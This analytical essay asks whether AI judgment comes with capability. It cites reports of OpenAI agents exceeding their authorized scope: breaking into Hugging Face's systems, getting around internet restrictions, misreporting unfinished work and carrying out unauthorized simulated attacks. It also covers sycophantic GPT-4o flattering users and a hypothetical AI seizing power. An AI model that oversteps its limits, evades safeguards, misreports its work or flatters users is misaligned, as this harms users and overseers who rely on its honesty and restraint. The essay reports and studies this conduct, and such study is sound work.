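Most tests of judgment put a short question to a model and score one reply. In use, a person may consult a chatbot about her marriage for months, and an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task) may work for hours with access to real accounts. Mistakes have real consequences, small errors build up over a long task, and situations arise that no test designer thought of. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

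This evidence lacks a comparison group. News reports describe failures but seldom mention how many similar tasks went well. Suppose an older agent handles 1 million tasks and oversteps its instructions in 10, while a newer one handles 10 million and oversteps in 40. The number of incidents quadruples, but the rate falls from 10 to 4 per million. Newer agents also get harder tasks and wider permissions, so even a rising rate might not mean worse judgment.

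### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised almost any idea uncritically and, according to VentureBeat (2025), that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's own monitoring supported these complaints. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

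The update combined several changes to post-training that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how giving users' ratings more weight can favor flattery over candor. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have a weight of 10%, the candid answer wins by 0.58 to 0.53. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.59 to 0.54, although the candid answer still scores higher on the main signal.

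OpenAI's tests before launch, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the new version because of the users' reaction. It later said this was the wrong decision.

A model became much more sycophantic after one training update, and OpenAI restored the old version within days. This is the closest to an experiment of all the deployment cases. Nothing suggests that the model's general capability differed between the two versions, though OpenAI's account gives no capability scores for either. The episode is therefore fairly good evidence that training can change sycophancy, which is one part of judgment, separately from capability.

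The system prompt may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. OpenAI blames the training but also says changing the prompt reduced much of the harm. If so, the updated model could still give more balanced answers when instructed to.

### How flattering advice affects people

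In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how often models side with users and how this affects them. They tested 11 models on 11,587 queries, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong in all 2,000. On average, the models endorsed the person's actions in 51% of these posts. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone had hung trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up, while the most popular human reply was that visitors should take their trash home.

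The study's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, because the gaps on the three sets of queries (48, 51 and 47) average about 49. The gap on the Reddit posts is partly a result of how Cheng and colleagues chose them. They used only posts where the community's verdict went against the poster and so set the human rate at zero, but individual readers would sometimes have disagreed with that verdict. Cheng and colleagues report that judgments from paid online raters led to similar conclusions.

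Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then compared replies that endorsed a person's conduct with replies that disapproved of it. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

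| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Flattery had about the same effect whether the wording was warm or neutral, and whether participants thought the adviser was a person or an AI system. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% better and trusted the flattering adviser more.

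The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval. They measured intentions and messages, not what people later did. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been at fault.

Still, the results resemble the self-distancing experiments in reverse. Flattering replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, and a single conversation made people less willing to question their own side, probably without changing their intelligence. The participants' ratings also cast doubt on studies in which people prefer a model's advice, since people can prefer bad advice too. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little incentive to remove sycophancy. If they are right, a model could become more capable of giving wise advice while its training increasingly discouraged it from doing so.

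### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2026, several of OpenAI's agents exceeded their scope, the set of actions that their users or developers had authorized. That summer, hundreds of internal agents assigned to complete a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article, also reports that the Australian government and the United Nations discovered less extensive intrusions by OpenAI's agents. In September, another agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions to consult a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

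Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse at staying within scope and at telling users truthfully what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, Jain says that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or communication.

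It would be easy to conclude that agents overstep more as they become more capable, but comparisons between OpenAI's models point in different directions:

| More capable model | Compared with | Staying within scope | Reporting its work honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better in OpenAI's tests, worse in a British simulation | Not compared here |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Worse | Worse |
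| GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra | Better | Better |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most alignment tests | More likely to omit known obstacles |

The results for Terra, a cheaper model, come from Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), which relays OpenAI's claims. Most of the table comes from OpenAI's unreplicated tests of its own products.

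The conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra come from very different tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both models faced the same work, the simulation provides a comparison that incident reports lack.

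The UK's AI Security Institute tested the models in simulated cybersecurity work, with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorized simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be right if the newer model behaves better in ordinary work but worse when an attack would help it finish its task.

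Counting completed attacks also mixes willingness with skill. Two models might both attempt an unauthorized attack in 32% of runs. If the weaker one succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90%, they complete attacks in 6.4% and 28.8% of runs, almost the same gap as in the British results. The number of attempts would be a better measure of judgment.

### Unwise, badly trained or badly set up?

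People who agree about what an agent did may explain it in three ways. The agent may lack wisdom, for example because it doesn't recognize when it should ask someone. Its training may have rewarded finished tasks so heavily that it puts finishing ahead of following its instructions. Or its developers may have made an ordinary mistake, such as giving vague instructions or leaving open a connection they meant to close.

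Only a lack of wisdom would count directly against the by-product view. If a faulty reward were the cause, capability might already have given the agent the ability to judge well, but the case would show that capability does not ensure the agent uses that ability. A setup mistake by itself is little evidence of how well the agent judges.

The explanations can overlap. If wisdom requires good aims, an agent with badly trained goals is also unwise, although the orthogonality thesis allows it to be highly intelligent. Vague instructions are only a partial excuse, because a sensible contractor who was unsure whether she could enter a neighbor's property would ask first.

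If an AI system stops overstepping when the task is run again with clearer limits, vague instructions were probably to blame. In some of the British simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets even after being told that anything not listed was out of scope, so vagueness does not explain those cases.

Investigators can also test the effect of restoring missing safeguards. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This supports the view that the setup was at fault, but a safeguard can block an action without improving the agent's judgment. To assess that judgment, investigators would also need to know whether the agent tried to get past the safeguard.

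Another approach is to show the agent a record of its own conduct, attributed to a different system, and ask whether that system acted properly. If the agent could not see the problem, it would seem to lack the relevant understanding. If it condemned the conduct but kept doing the same thing, the problem would be its tendencies rather than its understanding, which would be a version of Solomon's paradox. In the British simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. It seems to have known the limit and crossed it for a poor reason. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action, and the model may have recognized that the targets were simulated.

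Retraining would be the best test for a faulty reward. Developers could take two copies of one model, penalize only one for exceeding its scope, and compare them on unfamiliar tasks. If the penalty reduced overstepping without reducing capability, the reward would be a likely cause. GPT-6.1 Astra's errors fit this explanation. It became more persistent, more prone to overstep and less candid about unfinished work, and a reward for apparent completion would encourage all three. An agent that simply judged badly might stop too early about as often as it went too far. However, this is an inference from one model, and OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause when it shelved the release, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

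### Good judgment as a training aim

Anthropic trains its Claude models for good judgment rather than relying on capability alone to produce it. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it uses in training and which describes the character and conduct it wants the models to have. In it, Anthropic generally favors cultivating good values and judgment over imposing strict rules, and hopes that Claude will be wise as well as good. Anthropic reasons that judgment can adapt to situations that no rule anticipates, while rules are more predictable and harder to argue a model out of. It therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, in case training has left the model with mistaken values or beliefs.

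Anthropic's choice to train for good judgment shows that one leading developer considers such training worthwhile, but not that wisdom would fail to appear without it. Anthropic could believe that wisdom mostly comes with capability and still train for it as a precaution, because the consequences of being wrong are serious. The approach also relies on part of the by-product view, since a document that explains its reasons is useful only to a model that already understands a good deal about ethics and people.

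Stating an aim for a model's behavior does not guarantee the result. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has disclosed incidents in which test versions of its systems accessed outside platforms.

If Claude models do show good judgment, the constitution makes it harder to tell whether that comes from general capability, from training aimed at judgment, or from both. To find out, researchers would need a second model with the same pretraining and equally extensive post-training that did not aim at judgment, and would have to compare it with a Claude model in situations new to both.

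## What separability implies for treating wisdom as its own priority

Whether wisdom is separable from intelligence affects what AI researchers and developers should work on. Training an AI system for good judgment takes time and money that a developer could spend on something else. If greater capability will bring good judgment soon enough anyway, developers have little reason to train for it separately.

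### The argument from differential acceleration

Differential acceleration means speeding up one capacity relative to another, rather than both together. The argument for applying it to wisdom runs as follows:

1. As AI becomes more capable, people and AI systems face harder decisions with higher stakes, so they need more wisdom.
2. Without separate effort, wisdom will not grow fast enough to meet this need.
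3. Some efforts can raise wisdom without raising capability as much.
4. Therefore, wisdom deserves effort of its own.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) made a version of this argument in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, when he and AI Impacts offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on the subject. He defines wisdom roughly as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. In a clever but unwise plan, each step follows well from the one before, but the plan as a whole no longer serves its purpose. He is concerned about the wisdom of both people, whose experience will be a poor guide to the situations AI creates, and AI agents. In his most extreme example, an AI system wipes out humanity to secure its own power and later, on reflection, regrets it.

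Cotton-Barratt thinks that at any given level of general ability, an AI system's wisdom could keep pace with that ability or lag behind it. He allows that the objection that automating wisdom is just ordinary work on AI capabilities may be right, and he accepts that great wisdom probably requires much more general capability than AI had in 2024.

Premise 3 requires wisdom to be separable from capability by intervention. If every method that made AI systems 10% wiser also made them 10% more capable, no amount of effort could change the ratio between the two. Defining wisdom and capability differently would not establish the premise. Neither would a weak correlation between them across people or models, because the differences might have causes that nobody can control. But the premise only requires a way to raise wisdom without raising capability as much. It can be true even if nobody can raise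 capability without also raising wisdom.

Separability in development matters for premise 2, because that premise concerns what happens by default. But even if wisdom and capability always grow together, wisdom may grow too slowly.

### How a by-product can fall behind

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that wisdom W and capability C can both be measured in points, and that

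W = bC + S

where b is the wisdom that comes with each point of capability, and S is the wisdom that responds to separate effort. Suppose also that the wisdom needed is nC, because more capable systems take on weightier tasks. The gap between the wisdom needed and the wisdom available is then (n − b)C − S. With b = 0.5 and n = 0.8, it is 0.3C − S.

| Situation | C | S | Wisdom | Wisdom needed | Gap |
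|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Capability rises by 10 | 110 | 20 | 75 | 88 | 13 |
| Capability rises by 10 and S by 3 | 110 | 23 | 78 | 88 | 10 |

Ten more points of capability make the systems wiser by 5 points, but they widen the gap by 3 unless S rises too. If S never changed, wisdom and capability would be perfectly correlated across successive systems while the gap kept growing. So even when scores on a judgment test closely follow capability, as they do for several tests in *Safetywashing*, the systems may not have enough judgment.

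The illustration also shows how large a side effect on capability is acceptable. A training method that adds 2 points to S and 5 to capability narrows the gap by half a point. If it adds the same 2 points to S but 10 to capability, the gap widens by 1 point, even though the systems become 7 points wiser. Such side effects are likely, since Johnson and colleagues expect better metacognition to make AI more robust in unfamiliar environments as well as safer.

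In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, discussed an entry that proposed improving "cross-context deduction" in language models so that they could do philosophy. She guessed that success would advance dangerous capabilities more than the benefit to philosophy could justify.

Nobody has measured b or n, and the real relationships are unlikely to be linear. Human choices partly determine n. An agent that drafts payments for a person to approve needs less judgment than one that sends them itself, so developers can also narrow the gap by giving AI systems less authority.

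### If wisdom arrives by default and in time

If b is at least as large as n, each point of capability brings all the wisdom it requires. Unless AI systems start out with less wisdom than they need, a separate program to make them wise would be a waste, and the people working on it should turn to other problems.

Much of the debate about whether to expect wisdom as a by-product of general intelligence concerns philosophy, which Cotton-Barratt describes as trying to find answers by thinking, without being able to observe them. Philosophy is only part of wisdom, but it is a hard test for the by-product view because it provides so little feedback.

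*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) draws an optimistic conclusion from the work of the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who regards philosophy as a science with methods similar to those of other sciences. In his view, it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers. If so, AI systems that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on parts of a problem at once. The essay nonetheless concludes, without much confidence, that the pessimists are more likely to be right.

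In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might become competent at philosophy the way humans did. Our ancestors did not survive by holding correct philosophical views, but evolution gave them a general ability to reason, which people later used to make progress in philosophy. But careful reasoning might only make a mind's beliefs consistent and leave mistaken starting points in place. Bentham's Bulldog thinks either outcome is possible, and recommends philosophy tests and training against sloppy answers in any case.

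The analogy supports the claim that general ability eventually brings some wisdom, but not that the wisdom arrives in time. People were capable of philosophy long before they did it well, and they built powerful weapons without settling the ethics of war.

### If it arrives by default but late

Suppose that b is 0.9 and n is 0.8, so each added point of capability brings more wisdom than it requires. Suppose also that S is −15, perhaps because training has rewarded guessing or flattery. At a capability of 100, the systems have 75 points of wisdom and need 80. They have less wisdom than their work requires until capability reaches 150.

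Image generators went through something like this. Wei Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, noted that they could produce impressive landscapes but often drew hands with four or six fingers. In a later comment, he reported that the hands had become much better, though leading models still miscounted the fingers in a picture. Many people had worked on the problem, so this is not a clean example of improvement by default.

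A delay matters little for hands but could matter a great deal for irreversible decisions. A reader asked Dai why bad philosophy from AI should worry us more than, say, economic policies that only look good. He replied that a society can probably recover from bad economic policies, but might not recover if future technology let groups permanently lock in their present values and many did so to prove loyalty to a religion or ideology.

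Slowing AI progress may not help, because greater capability eventually brings wisdom. In this example, the gap lasts five years if capability rises by 10 points a year, and ten years if it rises by 5. It would be better to postpone irreversible decisions and keep people in charge of them until the systems' wisdom catches up. Separate work on wisdom would also help, even if it produced only a one-time gain, because raising S by 5 points would close the gap at once.

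Rudolf Laine, whose essays won the competition's largest prize, suggests one reason wisdom might come late. He thinks much of wisdom is "amortised", meaning that a person draws on past experience and thinking instead of searching through the alternatives afresh. An experienced nurse, for example, may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can explain why. According to AI Impacts' summary, he thinks this kind of thinking matters more when change is slow, so its relative importance will probably decline as AI speeds up change. In the illustration, b could fall just as n was rising.

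The philosopher David Manley, another judge, objected that inherited habits include superstitions as well as good sense. Following a traditional method of making arrows is wise only for someone who has reason to think it works better than anything she could invent. If Manley is right, wisdom lies more in knowing when to rely on experience than in having it, and rapid change might make that skill more valuable.

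### If it is separable but neglected

The case for treating wisdom as its own priority is strongest if capability alone brings too little wisdom, more work could make up the difference, and few people are doing that work. Targeted training improves at least one component of wisdom, declining to answer unanswerable questions.

Some of the winning entries propose work that could begin at once. Gabriel Recchia recommends building datasets that teach or test skills such as noticing errors and misleading statements. Outside researchers could do this work without access to unreleased models. Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley want government advisory bodies to develop AI systems that answer both the questions officials ask and the ones they should have asked.

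In January 2024, Dai complained that more people were visibly working on improving how AI draws hands than on improving its philosophical reasoning. The competition attracted 90 entries later that year, but Bradford Saad, one of its judges, still knew of very little work on automating wisdom. The topic is probably less neglected now that at least one leading developer trains its models for judgment.

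Chris Leong's third-prize essay for AI Impacts makes the most ambitious proposal. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve themselves, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Leong suggests aiming instead for a "wisdom explosion", in which a group of cooperating organizations, made up of people and AI systems, becomes steadily wiser. A wiser group is better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question, so it should find it easier to become wiser still.

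Leong thinks this would be safer than an intelligence explosion. Reckless developers would be less interested in wisdom, and less able to start the process because they would lack the wisdom it requires. It might also work with relatively weak AI models, since the wisest people we know are not all exceptionally intelligent.

The last point fits the weak correlations between wisdom and intelligence in people. But those correlations come only from humans, so we can't infer from them how much capability an AI model needs for wisdom. Leong concedes that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 made a wisdom explosion at low capability less likely, and that intelligence is easier to train because developers can use problems with known solutions.

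Compounding growth might not be fast enough either. Suppose that in the original illustration S starts at 20 and grows by 10% a year while capability rises by 10 points a year. In the first year S rises by 2 points, less than the 3 needed to keep pace, and the gap widens for five years. It then narrows and closes in the thirteenth year. If capability also grew by 10% a year, the gap would never close. A wisdom explosion would therefore have to begin early or compound faster than capability does.

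### If nobody knows how to raise it

Wisdom could be separable from capability without anyone knowing how to separate them. Dai, who describes himself as self-taught in both AI and philosophy, fears that this is true of philosophical competence. As with hands in AI image generation, the training data contains little good philosophy and a lot of unhelpful material under the same label. But anyone can photograph more hands or recognize that one with six fingers is wrong. Good philosophy is hard to produce on demand, nobody fully understands the principles behind it, and people disagree about which examples are good.

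Dai also replies to the argument from Williamson's view in a comment on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*. He notes that mathematics has a formal foundation in logic and set theory, and that science has a rough equivalent in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favors simpler explanations of the data. Philosophy has nothing comparable, which he attributes to how poorly we understand it. Someone on Williamson's side could answer that scientists made great progress for centuries before anyone formalized induction, so a formal theory may not be necessary. But that progress depended heavily on experiments, which many philosophical questions do not allow.

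Thane Ruthenis, who won second prize, similarly argues in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* that the main obstacle to automating philosophy or wisdom is the lack of definitions precise enough to guide research and to judge whether an attempt has succeeded. He proposes some definitions, but Manley thinks they describe only one thing that philosophers do and one thing that wise people do.

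If no reliable method exists, a large training program would be premature. A developer that trained a model on what its raters took for wisdom might make the model more persuasive instead of wiser. Basic research on what good judgment consists of and how to recognize it would be more useful. Slower progress in capability would also help, which it would not do if wisdom came late by default. With b = 0.5 and n = 0.8, halving the pace of capability progress from 10 points a year to 5 would slow the gap's growth from 3 points a year to 1.5 while researchers looked for a method.

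A more hopeful response is to let future AI systems solve the problem. Bentham's Bulldog expects a world with superintelligence to have much more intellectual labor for finding better methods, and describes two methods people might try.

In one approach, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers train the systems to do better. The improved systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can write. It would fail if graders mistook eloquence for insight, as raters of written advice sometimes seem to, because each generation would pass the mistake on to the next.

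The other method comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different habits of reasoning, such as how much weight they give to intuition. They would then test which habits work best on questions with checkable answers, including forecasts, and trust the best systems on questions whose answers can't be checked. But good habits may not carry over. One older model learned to judge what it knew from trivia questions, and this ability carried over only partly to school mathematics. A superintelligent system might generalize better.

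Both methods also have a timing problem. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that designing a reliable method might require the ability it is supposed to produce. Even if AI systems can eventually improve their own judgment, people would have to avoid serious mistakes until then.

### Whether AI systems should be wise themselves

Some critics accept that the world needs more wisdom but doubt that it should come from AI. In *Tentatively against making AIs wise*, Oscar Delaney argues that early systems should be smart but not wise. People can check a careful argument line by line but have to take a wise intuition on trust, so he thinks they should rely on their own moral intuitions for now.

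Delaney's argument depends on defining wisdom as intuitive. If wisdom includes metacognition, a system that states its doubts and explains why it chose one approach over another is both wiser and easier to check. Manley nevertheless shares some of the concern. After reading the entries, he distinguished between making AI wise and using AI to improve human thinking, and he was more enthusiastic about the second. For example, a program that maps the arguments in a debate could help people judge better without being wise itself.

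Making AI wise could also conflict with making it safe. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that a philosophically competent AI system should be uncertain about what values are and whether morality is objective, because nobody has settled these questions. If morality might be objective, the system cannot be sure that doing what people want is right. Safety training that rewards complete commitment to human wishes could weaken one part of wisdom by suppressing this reasoning or teaching the system to hide its doubts.

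A commenter on Dai's essay suggests dividing the work among systems. Some would research philosophy without acting on their conclusions, others would use the results to plan on behalf of people, and simple tools would just follow instructions. The commenter is not certain that this would avoid the conflict. People would also still have to decide which of the philosophical conclusions to act on, and they would need some wisdom to decide well.
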